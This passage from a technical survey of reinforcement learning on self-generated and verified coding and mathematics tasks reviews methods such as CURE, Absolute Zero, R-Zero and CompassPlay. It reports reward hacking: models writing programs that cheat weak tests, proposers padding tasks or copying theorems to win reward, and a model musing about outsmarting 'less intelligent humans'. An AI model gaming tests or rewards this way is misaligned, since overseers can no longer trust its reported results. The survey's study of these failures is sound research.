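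Such weaknesses are common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites an audit of two public collections of coding tasks for reinforcement learning. For between 25% and 28.5% of the tasks examined, the tests accepted at least one wrong solution. The CodeContests tests also accepted wrong solutions, but this only inflated AlphaCode's scores.

### Models that pass without solving the task

A program may pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because of an ordinary mistake rather than reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) separates the two by examining programs that passed the visible tests and counting only confirmed cheating. The share of cheats on HumanEval rose in every model after fine-tuning, even though the models had not trained on those exercises. The rate was highest in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open coding model, where 41% of passing programs were cheats after RLVR.

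This high rate comes from an experiment designed to study cheating, so it probably overstates how often models cheat after ordinary training. More worryingly, the cheating spread to tasks outside the training set.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) looks for weak tests by having a model try to write code changes that pass the tests but behave differently from the known correct fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks in a public benchmark. The 134 AI systems on the benchmark's leaderboard scored 28.6 percentage points higher on these tasks than on others that people had rated equally difficult.

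Most of that gap can be explained without cheating, since a task that Sonnet could pass was likely to be easier for other models too. A modest difference remained after the researchers allowed for this. Leaderboard scores alone therefore cannot show how much cheating goes on, so somebody has to examine the programs.

### Training a model to write the tests

A model could write better tests to replace weak ones. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a method called CURE to train a single model to write both programs and *unit tests*. Each unit test gives an input and the output a program should produce.

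For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. The system runs every program on all of these tests and on the trusted tests that come with the problem. It rewards programs only for passing the trusted tests, so the model gains nothing by writing easy tests for its own programs.

CURE rewards a test for separating correct programs from incorrect ones, using the trusted tests to decide which programs are correct. A simpler reward, 1 if all the correct programs pass and 0 otherwise, would also be 1 for a useless test that every program passes.

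Suppose four of the 16 programs are correct and 12 are wrong. A new test scores +9 if all four correct programs pass it and nine of the wrong ones fail. If even one correct program fails, the score is minus the number of wrong programs that pass, so it would be −3 if three of them passed. A test that every program passes scores 0.

Wang and colleagues derived this reward by asking when it is safe to choose the program that passes the most model-written tests. They assumed that a right program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one. On an average test, the right program's lead over a wrong one is then

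μ = *p*ᵤ(1 − *p*₀₁) − (1 − *p*ᵤ)*p*₀₀

Here *p*ᵤ is the share of tests that are correct, *p*₀₁ is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and *p*₀₀ is the chance that it passes an incorrect one. Adding tests makes the choice more reliable if μ is positive and less reliable if μ is negative.

If *p*₀₁ is 40% and *p*₀₀ is 15%, for example, μ is zero when only a fifth of the tests are correct, so even a thousand tests would not help. When four-fifths are correct, μ rises to 0.45. This matters because small models write poor tests at first. Only 20.7% of the tests that Qwen2.5-14B wrote for a sample of Codeforces problems were correct before CURE training, compared with 82.3% afterward.

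Its programming improved less, with the share of those problems it solved in one attempt rising from 7.3% to 12.1%. When it wrote 16 programs and used 16 of its own tests to choose one, the share rose from 12.5% to 25.9%, so better tests helped it more in recognizing good programs than in writing them.

With CURE's reward, a wrong program still had a 36.5% chance of passing a correct test, compared with 42.2% under the simple reward. A program has to pass many tests, which reduces the risk of accepting a wrong one, but tests with the same gap in coverage will all miss the same mistake.

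Wang and colleagues also trained another model using tests from a smaller CURE model as the only reward, and the gains were similar to those from trusted tests. CURE still depends on human work, though, because the test writer had learned from problems with trusted tests.

Without such training, models can write poor tests even when the tests are meant to repair a weak test suite. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, 61.9% of the repair tests that models wrote failed on the known correct fix. Running each new test on a program known to work catches this kind of error.

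### Building tasks from working code

*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied that check on a large scale. The system starts with working open-source software. An AI agent picks a feature, removes the code that implements it, and describes what the feature should do. A solver then has to rebuild the feature. The original code serves as the reference solution, but the solver may implement the feature differently.

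Another agent writes the tests by running the original code and recording what it does. The agents then remove any requirement the description does not mention, such as the exact wording of an error message. The system runs the tests six times to check that they fail without the feature and pass with the original code.

These checks would still miss many wrong programs, so Ye and colleagues added three filters:

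- An agent searches the task's files for leftover copies of the answer. If it finds a way to cheat, the task goes.
- A coding agent attempts the task four times, and a reviewer compares its programs with the description. The task goes if a wrong program passes or a right one fails.
- A strong model makes several attempts, and the task stays only if some pass and some fail, since GRPO needs a mix.

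In *The Midas Touch for Code*, Maier (2026) reports that the pool began with 22,575 candidates and ended with 5,545 tasks in 23 programming languages. The typical missing feature takes about 142 lines of code.

Ye and colleagues trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 on these tasks with GRPO. Its score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of software repairs, rose from 10.0% to 21.7%. On ProgramBench, where models write whole programs, the share of tasks on which it passed at least 95% of the tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%.

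The trained model also read more of the existing code before making changes and ran a wider variety of checks on its work. Attempts that included such checks succeeded about four percentage points more often than other attempts at the same task.

To measure the value of the filtering, Ye and colleagues trained the same model on about 8,000 tasks that had not been through the cleaning, the repeated test runs or the three filters. It scored about 17.1% on DeepSWE, while a model trained on only 1,000 filtered tasks scored 17.6%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of false passes, because the unfiltered set also included tasks that were impossible, too easy or broken in other ways.

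## How Absolute Zero sets and solves its own coding tasks

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) rewards the proposer as well as the solver, unlike the method of Haluptzok and colleagues. A single language model invents small programming tasks, tries to solve them and learns from both roles, with the Python interpreter as the verifier. When the solver improves, the proposer has to find harder tasks to keep earning its reward, so this is self-play in the strict sense.

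### One program, three tasks

Every task starts from a program, an input, and the output the program gives for that input. The system hides one of the three and asks the solver for it. This program, slightly shortened, comes from a training run:

```python
def f(numbers):
    swap = {0: 2, 1: 3, 2: 1, 3: 0, 4: 4}
    return sum(swap[n] for n in numbers)
```

It replaces each number in a list with another number and adds up the results. For the input [1, 2, 3], the replacements are 3, 1 and 0, so the output is 4. The program can produce three kinds of task:

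- **Deduction.** The solver sees the program and the input [1, 2, 3] and has to predict the output, 4.
- **Abduction.** The solver sees the program and the output 4 and has to find an input. The original [1, 2, 3] is correct, but so are [4] and [0, 0], because the verifier runs the program on the solver's input and compares only the outputs.
- **Induction.** The solver has to write the program. It sees five pairs of inputs and outputs, along with a short message from the proposer, and its program must also work on five hidden pairs.

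In this case the visible pairs were [0] → 2, [1, 2, 3] → 4, [4, 1] → 7, [2, 1, 0] → 6 and [3, 0, 2, 4] → 7. The only hint in the message was that the function turns a list of integers into a single integer. A solver that guesses the general rule can still work out every replacement, because the pairs give five equations in five unknowns. A program that only stores the visible answers would fail on the hidden pairs.

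To set a deduction or abduction task, the proposer reads six earlier tasks and writes a different program with an input. Python then runs the program to get the output, so the answer is correct even if the proposer could not have solved the task. The system rejects programs that crash, use banned modules such as `random`, or give different outputs when run twice. For induction, the proposer takes an existing program and writes ten inputs and a message.

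### What each role earns

The solver makes eight attempts at each new task. If *s* is the share that succeed, the proposer's reward is 1 − *s*, except that it is 0 when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails:

| Successful attempts out of eight | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's reward | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |

The solver learns little from tasks it always or never gets right. Without the exception for tasks that the solver always fails, the proposer could earn the maximum reward of 1 every time by writing impossibly tangled code.

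The table seems to favor tasks that the solver gets right one time in eight, but luck also matters. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, the proposer's average reward is

(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸

where the second term removes the reward for cases in which all eight attempts fail. The average is highest, at about 0.65, when *p* is about 26%. At 1% it is only 0.07, because all eight attempts usually fail. The proposer therefore does best with tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time, whereas Yoshiyama and colleagues' reward peaks at half.

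The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a badly formatted answer. A proposal that fails the Python checks also receives −1.

One model plays both roles, so each training step updates them together. A step uses 64 examples from each of six groups, with one group for each combination of role and task type. The credit calculation is the same as in GRPO, except that each group contains examples from many tasks instead of several answers to one task.

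Separate averages for each task type give more credit for success at harder types. Suppose 48 of 64 deduction answers are right but only 16 of 64 induction answers are, and all 128 are well formatted. A right deduction answer then gets +0.58 credit and a right induction answer gets +1.73. With one average for both types, each would get +1.

The proposer gets no reward if the solver always fails, so the two roles are not pure opponents. When Zhao and colleagues removed the comments from proposed programs to make the tasks harder, performance dropped significantly. They suggest that the comments had given the solver hints that made some otherwise impossible tasks solvable.

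### Gains in coding and mathematics

The researchers tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. These are the average scores before and after training, in percent:

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
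| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |

Larger Qwen models gained more overall, but only because their mathematics scores improved more. Coding gains were about the same for the 3B and 14B models. The 14B model also started with a lower mathematics score than the 7B model, which left it more room to improve.

Absolute Zero's 7B coding model, trained without any human-written tasks, averaged 50.4% overall. The best comparable model trained on human-written tasks, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 48.6% after training on 57,000 of them. However, Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general-purpose version of Qwen2.5-7B, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8% when it started from the same model. Training on human-written tasks also gave a slightly higher score on Llama, 20.5% against 19.2%. Across these comparisons, the self-set tasks worked about as well as human-written ones.

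The gains in mathematics are more surprising, since all the training tasks were coding tasks. Models trained on human-written coding tasks improved by an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. Most of those models started out much better at mathematics, so they had less room to improve. Two started from the same 7B coding model as Absolute Zero and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, while Absolute Zero gained 15.2.

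One likely reason is that ordinary coding tasks require a program, while deduction and abduction make the solver work through a calculation step by step. Combining task types also helped. With the general-purpose 7B model, training on deduction alone raised the mathematics score from 27.5% to 32.0%, and training on all three task types raised it to 38.4%.

### What "zero data" leaves out

"Zero data" means that this stage of training used no human-written tasks or answers. The model had already learned from human text and code, and the small gains on Llama suggest that how much it had learned made a large difference. The Python interpreter, which people also made, supplied every correct answer.

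People also designed the task templates. The proposer's instructions define the three task types, call for long chains of reasoning, and suggest data structures and techniques such as trees, graphs and dynamic programming. The researchers provided one starting program, which returns its input unchanged, though they report that the model could have begun without it.

These instructions help explain a passage that Zhao and colleagues called the "uh-oh moment". While inventing a deduction task, the Llama model wrote that it should design a "ludicrous and convoluted" function and that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

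The model was responding to a prompt for a task that would be hard for a "test subject" to solve, and the reward favored difficulty, so the passage is weak evidence of any wider hostility. But it was one of several worrying examples, and nobody reviews the tasks or the reasoning during this kind of training. The researchers concluded that such training still needs human oversight.

Another limitation is that a model can learn only so much from an interpreter. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) imagine a person who can learn only from a Python interpreter. This person might master every detail of the language but would not discover the knowledge contained in real software projects.

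### Planting and repairing bugs in real software

Self-play SWE-RL takes its tasks from real projects. One model acts as both the proposer, which plants bugs, and the solver, which repairs them. The model receives each project ready to run, but without bug reports or instructions for running the tests.

A round works as follows:

1. The proposer explores the project, finds tests that pass and writes a script to run them.
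2. It breaks the code by deleting substantial parts or undoing past changes, then removes or weakens some of the tests that would reveal the damage.
3. The system checks that the bug makes tests fail and that the weakened tests hide some of those failures. It also restores each damaged file on its own, and rejects the bug unless every such repair makes at least one failing test pass.
4. The solver sees the broken project and the changes needed to restore the original tests, which show what the code should do. It earns +1 if its repair passes all the tests and −1 otherwise. The system puts the original test files back before grading, so editing them does not help.

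If a repair fails, the system can turn the resulting code into a new bug. Unlike bugs made by deleting code, these resemble the mistakes programmers make while working.

The proposer earns −1 for an invalid bug. For a valid bug, it earns 1 − 1.8*s*, where *s* is the solver's success rate, or −0.8 if the solver always or never fixes the bug. The reward for valid bugs is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so it favors the same level of difficulty.

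Wei and colleagues started from a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model. Self-play training raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The self-play model kept scoring higher than the same model trained on human-written bug reports and tests from the same projects. The benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks never used, so the model had learned more than how to handle its own task format.

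The method still relies on code and original tests from human projects. The instructions for planting bugs also affect how well training works. When the researchers simply asked for a bug, the proposer tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and training on these worked worst. Telling it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and combining this with undoing past changes worked best.

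### Setting tasks by doing them first

When a task involves a long series of actions, such as finding information in one app and using it in another, a proposer often cannot tell in advance which goals are possible. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by having the proposer carry out a task before setting it.

In an early round in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, the proposer put a spoon in a drawer and set that as the task. In a later round, it took a plate from a cabinet, cooled it in the fridge and put it back. The system saved the household's state after the plate was cool and again at the end. A solver starts from the same household and has to reach the same final state, by any route.

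The intermediate states allow partial credit. A solver that completes the task earns 1, and one that fails earns the share of intermediate states it reached. This matters most on hard tasks, where most attempts fail. If the solver succeeds 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts contains no success about 85% of the time. With only pass-or-fail rewards, such a group would give GRPO no training signal, but partial credit can still reward some failed attempts more than others.

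The proposer's difficulty reward peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. The proposer also earns 0.3 for each distinct subtask it declares and for each type of action it uses. These bonuses could encourage padding. In one example, the proposer declared logging in to Spotify as a subtask, despite instructions not to. On average, however, a larger share of the proposer's actions contributed to the final task when the method included subtasks.

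Liu and colleagues compared the results with training on human-written tasks. The table gives success rates for a 4-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a simulated science lab, and for a 30-billion-parameter model in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps:

| | Before training | Explorer-Zero | Human-written tasks | Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 17.1% | 85.1% | 95.7% | 98.6% |
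| ScienceWorld | 7.0% | 42.9% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| AppWorld | 25.2% | 59.7% | 62.7% | 69.2% |

Human-written tasks were still better on their own, but using both was better than either. Some of that gain may come from the additional training.

When the AppWorld proposer wrote its tasks without acting first, the solver scored 29.5%. Acting first raised this to 45.8%, and adding subtasks raised it to 59.7%. The version that did not act first also had to treat the solver's most common result as correct, so wrong reference answers probably explain part of its low score.

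### Why difficulty is a poor guide

Rewarding the proposer for difficulty seems to add little. Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, while the same model kept writing tasks without being rewarded for them. The general-purpose 7B model still improved from 39.8% to 45.4%, about four-fifths of the gain from the full method, which reached 46.8%.

Wei and colleagues found almost no benefit from including the solver's success rate in the proposer's reward, compared with only checking whether a bug was valid. They suspect that the rate, a single number estimated from a few attempts, gives the proposer too little information about what makes a good bug.

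A more basic problem is that equally difficult tasks can teach very different things. For example, a proposer could keep the solver's success rate at the ideal level by setting only multiplication problems and lengthening the numbers whenever the solver improved.

The most direct way to measure a task's value is to train a copy of the solver on it and see whether the copy improves. An earlier method, SOAR, does this for groups of tasks, but it takes a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* (2026) estimates a task's value with less compute by using the *gradient*, which describes how training on a solution would change the solver's parameters.

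CompassPlay computes one gradient for a correct solution to the proposed task and another for a set of reference problems that represent the skill the researchers want. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

**g** · **r** / (‖**g**‖ ‖**r**‖)

where **g** is the task's gradient and **r** is the reference gradient. The reward is 1 if both point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposed. CompassPlay recomputes the gradients as the solver learns.

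Suppose a model has only two parameters and the reference gradient is (3, 4). Task A has a gradient of (4, 3), and task B has a gradient of (4, −3). If the solver solves each task in two of eight attempts, Absolute Zero gives the proposer a reward of 0.75 for each. CompassPlay gives 0.96 for A and 0 for B, because a small training step on A would improve performance on the reference problems, while a step on B would have almost no effect.

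For coding self-play, the reference was a set of 32 human-written mathematics problems with solutions. The model never trained on them directly, but they influenced the choice of tasks, so this version is no longer free of human data.

The experiments started from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and used slightly different benchmarks from Absolute Zero's:

| Method | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 40.5% |
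| Solver training only | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty reward | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| CompassPlay | 58.4% | 50.4% |

The difficulty reward helped a little with coding but not with mathematics. CompassPlay did better on both, though its mathematics result is uncertain because scores varied widely across the three runs. It used about a third more computing time. With equal time, its lead over the difficulty reward shrank to about one point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

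The choice of reference can also give the proposer a shortcut. In an experiment on formal proofs, the proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the solver's proof was the reference. Repeating the theorem earned a high reward because it gave a nearly identical gradient. After 75 rounds, 96% of the tasks eligible for the reward were close copies.

The researchers fixed this by multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the new theorem's wording differed from the original, which cut the share of close copies to below 0.5%. The corrected method proved as many theorems in 93 rounds as the difficulty reward did in 150, using 40% less computing time. With only one run of each method, the corrected method had proved 2,031 of the 3,323 target theorems after 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward.

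## How training on self-set tasks collapses, and what prevents it

Absolute Zero accepts a self-set task only if Python can run the program and gets the same output twice. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can collapse without a check of this kind. Before training, the paper's model correctly predicted the output of 14% of test programs. After training on its own tasks, it reached about 70% with the check and fell below 1% without it.

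### Seven versions of the same training

The setup closely follows the deduction tasks of Zhao and colleagues, with Qwen3-4B-Base as both proposer and solver. Pu and colleagues varied three parts of this loop.

A *data gate* controls which self-set tasks enter the training pool. It admits a task only if the task's program runs and gives the same output twice. When the gate is off, anything the system can parse enters the pool.

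The solver writes 16 answers to each task. In some runs, Python checks the answers, and each earns 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. Other runs use a *self-consistency reward*, which is the share of the 16 answers that agree with the one being scored. If 12 of the 16 are the same, each of those 12 earns 0.75, even if it is wrong.

The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate. The checked version compares the solver's answers with Python's output, while the unchecked version compares them with the output the proposer wrote down with the task.

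Python has quirks that could affect the results, so the researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny language of their own, which the model had not seen before. It has 15 operators and two variables, and every valid expression gives one whole number. For example, ADD(MAX(x, 3), NEG(y)) gives 3 when x is 5 and y is 2.

| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
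| *Before training* | | | 14% | 53% |
| On | checked | checked | 71% | 61% |
| On | checked | self-consistency | 67% | 63% |
| On | unchecked | self-consistency | 67% | 60% |
| Off | checked | checked | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | unchecked | checked | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | checked | self-consistency | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | unchecked | self-consistency | 0.7% | 18% |

With the gate on, a solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself did almost as well as one whose answers were checked. These runs still had outside help, because the gate uses Python to remove programs that crash or have no single right output, though it never gives the solver an answer. On the remaining programs, correct answers always match one another while mistakes can differ, so agreement is probably a reasonable sign that an answer is correct.

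Every Python run without the gate collapsed. The model also got worse at tasks it had not trained on, such as finding a function's input and writing code from a description. The runs with the gate improved on both.

### Agreeing on a wrong answer

A self-consistency reward strengthens whichever answer is already most common. Suppose seven of the 16 answers are "12", which is wrong, five are "14", which is right, and the other four all differ. The rewards are 7/16 for each "12", 5/16 for each "14" and 1/16 for each of the rest. GRPO then gives each "12" a credit of +0.89 and each "14" only +0.05. Training therefore makes the wrong answer more likely, so it will probably appear even more often in the next group of answers.

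Once all 16 answers agree, the solver cannot earn any more reward, so nothing in training corrects it if the shared answer is wrong. Pu and colleagues tracked the difference between the solver's reward and its real accuracy. In the Python runs without a gate, this difference rose to almost 1 within about 200 steps, which means the solver was earning nearly full reward while getting nearly every answer wrong.

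After the solver had settled into a false consensus, broken tasks earned it higher rewards than sound ones did, because a task with no definite answer is easy to agree on. The broken tasks therefore had a large influence on training.

The same collapse occurred in the tiny language, so Python's quirks cannot be the cause. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) lists several other studies in which rewarding agreement pushed a model towards the answer it was already most likely to give. It recommends testing any apparent gain from such rewards on more than one model.

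### Tasks with no single right output

Solvers with checked rewards also collapsed in Python, for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output can change from run to run. For example, Python may print a set of words in a different order each time. The same prediction can then be right in one run and wrong in the next, so a reward based on Python's output gives the solver very little useful signal.

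This cannot happen in the tiny language, where solvers with checked rewards stayed near their starting point of 53% without a gate. The test had only 150 questions, so chance could shift a score by several points, which makes the 58% result hard to distinguish from the gated ones. Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tried was enough without a gate. That is true of Python, but the tiny language needs no separate gate against ambiguous tasks because its interpreter already rules them out.

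### Why checking the proposer's reward sped up the collapse

With the gate off and the solver rewarded for self-consistency, training collapsed in fewer steps when the proposer's reward was checked against Python than when it wasn't. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that a checked reward leads the proposer to write clean, well-formed programs, and that the solver reaches a false consensus on these sooner.

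This explanation is not fully convincing, because the gate also gives the solver clean programs, and the solver learns well from them. The proposer's reward may be part of the problem, since it is highest when the solver is wrong every time. Absolute Zero gives its proposer no reward for such tasks. Here, a checked proposer can get the maximum reward by finding tasks on which the solver confidently gives the same wrong answer each time, and training then makes the solver more confident.

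The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. The paradox also concerns only the speed of the collapse, not its extent. In the tiny language, the run with the checked proposer ended at 38%, and the run with the unchecked proposer ended at 18%.

### Opening the gate slightly

Pu and colleagues then let some failed tasks through the gate. At a leak rate of 0.4, a task that fails the check still has a 40% chance of entering the pool. The share of bad tasks in the pool also depends on what fraction of the proposer's tasks are bad. If half of them fail the check, the gate admits 20 bad tasks for every 50 good ones, so 29% of the admitted tasks are bad.

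Neither role had a checked reward in these runs. The model's final score on predicting Python outputs was 67.4% with no leak, 66.8% at a leak rate of 0.05 and 65.1% at 0.2, but only 0.4% at a leak rate of 0.4.

The problem appeared in training at a much lower leak rate than in the test. At a leak rate of just 0.05, the difference between the solver's reward and its real accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. An average over several kinds of test hid the problem even at a leak rate of 0.4. Output prediction had already collapsed by then, but the average was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value.

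These results look worse than the theory of noisy verifiers predicts. In that theory, training should still work as long as *J*, the share of the learning signal that survives the verifier's errors, is positive. Treating the gate as the verifier gives a *J* of 0.6 at a leak rate of 0.4. Pu and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since bad tasks in the pool also change what the proposer writes next. But the comparison is loose, because the theory describes errors in a reward that checks answers, and these solvers had no such reward.

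Training can also stall under a strict gate. In the run with both rewards checked, the model improved quickly for 160 steps and more slowly until about step 440, then stopped. Late in the leak experiment's strict run, fewer than 1% of proposals were entering the pool. Loosening the gate to a leak of 0.05 after 150 strict steps did not help. Accuracy held until step 400 but had dropped to 42.0% by step 450, compared with 67.4% under the strict gate. The same leak from the start lowered accuracy by less than a point, so some of the drop may be chance variation between runs. The researchers suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside the loop.

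### R-Zero and the majority vote

A mathematics question in ordinary language has no interpreter to run it. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used the solver's most common answer in place of a checked one. The proposer and solver begin as copies of the same model but train separately, in rounds:

1. The proposer learns to write questions that split the solver's answers. Its reward has the same form as Yoshiyama and colleagues' and is highest when half of ten answers match the most common one. A question that resembles others in the same batch earns less.
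2. The proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label. The system keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match its label.
3. The solver trains with GRPO and earns 1 for each answer that matches the label.

The filter in step 2 is a kind of data gate. It removes easy questions and many garbled ones that produce inconsistent answers, but it relies entirely on the solver's own answers.

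R-Zero worked well at first. After three rounds, it had raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6% to 49.1%. With an untrained proposer, the score reached only 45.0%, so training the proposer mattered more here than in Absolute Zero.

In the fourth round the score fell to 46.5%. Smaller models declined sooner, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round.

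The labels had also been getting worse. Judged against answers from Google's Gemini, the share of the 4B model's labels that were right fell from 71% in the first round to 56%, 49% and 42% in the next three. This was predictable, because the proposer's reward is highest when half of the solver's answers disagree with the label, which trains the proposer to write questions on which a vote is unreliable.

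*Learning What to Practice* (2026) found a similar decline using answers that people had verified. Over five rounds of unguided question-writing, the accuracy of majority-vote labels fell from 83% to 65%. Training the solver with a memory that guided its practice raised that accuracy to 72% on the same final questions.

Wrong labels do not fully explain R-Zero's decline. The 0.6B model began to get worse when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4B model kept improving until fewer than half were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on its own output also makes it less varied and strengthens its existing biases.

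They also tried using a single model for both roles. Its performance peaked after the first round, and by the third only 33% of its labels were right. The researchers think a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but it gets its labels by running Python, so overconfidence cannot affect them.

### New wording, same mathematics

R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares only the wording of questions, and only within one batch. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, show how much repetition this misses. The generated questions they collected include these:

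- Three differently worded questions all ask for the number of ways to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent.
- One question asks for the smallest *n* such that *n* is divisible by 3, *n* + 1 by 4 and *n* + 2 by 5. Others replace these divisors with 5, 7 and 11, or with 3, 5 and 7.
- One question asks how many ways there are to paint ten houses in a row with three colors so that no neighbors match. Another has a mayor, 20 houses and ten colors.

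The house questions have the same solution. The first house can be any of *k* colors and each later house any of the other *k* − 1, which gives *k*(*k* − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ ways for *n* houses. For the smaller town this is 3 × 2⁹, or 1,536.

GPT-4o compared new R-Zero questions with the most similar ones from earlier rounds and judged 71% to be duplicates at first and 84% later. It was told to be strict and to count any question that used the same technique as a duplicate, so the rise is more informative than the percentages themselves.

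R-Diverse compares questions by how they are solved instead of how they are worded. A coding model turns each question into a short Python function, with the numbers as inputs and neutral names such as *x* and *y* for everything else. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits then yields almost the same code as one about cars and motorcycles. A second model converts the code into a list of numbers to measure similarity. The proposer loses reward if a question is too close to any earlier question, or to earlier questions on average. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data.

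In Li, He and colleagues' tests, R-Zero's 4B model had fallen to 42.9% by the fifth round, losing nearly all of its gains. R-Diverse reached 52.6% and was still improving. Removing R-Diverse's memory of earlier questions lowered its score by 3.0 points, and removing its comparison of solution methods lowered it by 2.1.

R-Diverse improved for five rounds while still getting its labels from majority votes, so repetition probably harmed R-Zero more than wrong labels did. But five rounds is a short test. The method in *Learning What to Practice* also improved for that long, then lost about a point over the next two rounds.

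Variety also does not ensure that a question makes sense. Li, He and colleagues present one fifth-round question as a sign of growing sophistication. It calls a number *n* "super-divisible" if φ(*n*) leaves a prime remainder when divided by every divisor of *n*, where φ(*n*) is the count of numbers up to *n* that share no factor with it other than 1. The question asks for the smallest such *n* with one further property. No such number exists, because 1 divides every *n* and always leaves a remainder of 0, which is not prime. A majority vote can still give this question a label if enough of the solver's guesses happen to match.

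### Programs with a proof

A formal verifier is much stricter than a vote or a set of tests. *Propose, Solve, Verify* uses Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs. The proposer writes a *specification*, a mathematical statement of which inputs a function accepts and what must be true of its output. The solver writes the program and hints for the proof. If Verus accepts the program, it meets the specification for every permitted input, including those no test would have tried.

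The method starts with 274 specifications translated from an existing collection and repeats these steps:

1. The solver, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, writes ten programs for each specification, and Verus checks them.
2. The system fine-tunes the original model on one verified program per specification.
3. It labels each specification by the solver's success rate: easy (80% or more), medium (20% to 80%), hard (below 20%) or impossible (0%).
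4. The proposer sees 12 labeled examples and writes new specifications at a requested difficulty.

The proposer's parameters never change. It adapts only because the examples and labels in its prompt do.

The training did not use GRPO because GRPO would have penalized the solver for correct programs that Verus rejects when it cannot complete the proof.

The table shows how often the first program passed Verus on three sets of problems. Training used only specifications from the first set and new ones based on them:

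| Training | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original specifications only | 34.5% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Full method | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| No difficulty labels | 60.2% | 23.0% | 13.8% |
| Same examples in every prompt | 55.0% | 20.3% | 14.3% |
| No verification of programs | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |

The new specifications nearly doubled the first score when the solver trained only on programs that passed the verifier, but brought no clear benefit on any of the three sets when it trained on all of its programs, right or wrong.

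Difficulty labels helped only a little, as in Absolute Zero. They gave weak control over difficulty, since the solver succeeded 55% of the time on specifications meant to be easy and 36% on those meant to be hard. Changing the examples mattered more, because it produced about two and a half times as many distinct specifications.

Updating the solver and the examples often was also important. Using 1,000 new specifications in a single round gave 21.0% on Dafny2Verus, while spreading them over five rounds gave 42.3%. More specifications raised scores further on Dafny2Verus and MBPP. On HumanEval, going from 4,000 to 32,000 per round made almost no difference unless training started from HumanEval's own specifications.

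### Theorems padded with "or"

A perfect checker keeps wrong answers out of training, but the proposer can still drift towards useless tasks. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, saw this happen in Lean, a formal language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They started with a 7-billion-parameter prover and tried to prove as many of 3,323 target theorems as possible.

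For each unproved target, the proposer writes a related but simpler theorem. The solver then attempts every target and every proposed theorem eight times, and trains on its successful proofs of the harder ones. A proposer rewarded only for difficulty learns to write long conclusions made of many alternatives. Late in training, more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions containing "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and its conclusions were nearly ten times as long as the targets'.

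A statement such as "A or B or C" follows from any one of its parts. The proposer can therefore make a theorem awkward enough that many proof attempts fail while keeping it provable, and the difficulty reward favors such theorems.

The remedy was a third role, the Guide, played by a frozen copy of the starting model. The Guide compares each proposed theorem with its target and scores relevance from 0 to 5, complexity from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and 0 if not. If *s* is the solver's success rate, the proposer's reward before scaling is

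(1 − *s*) × max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

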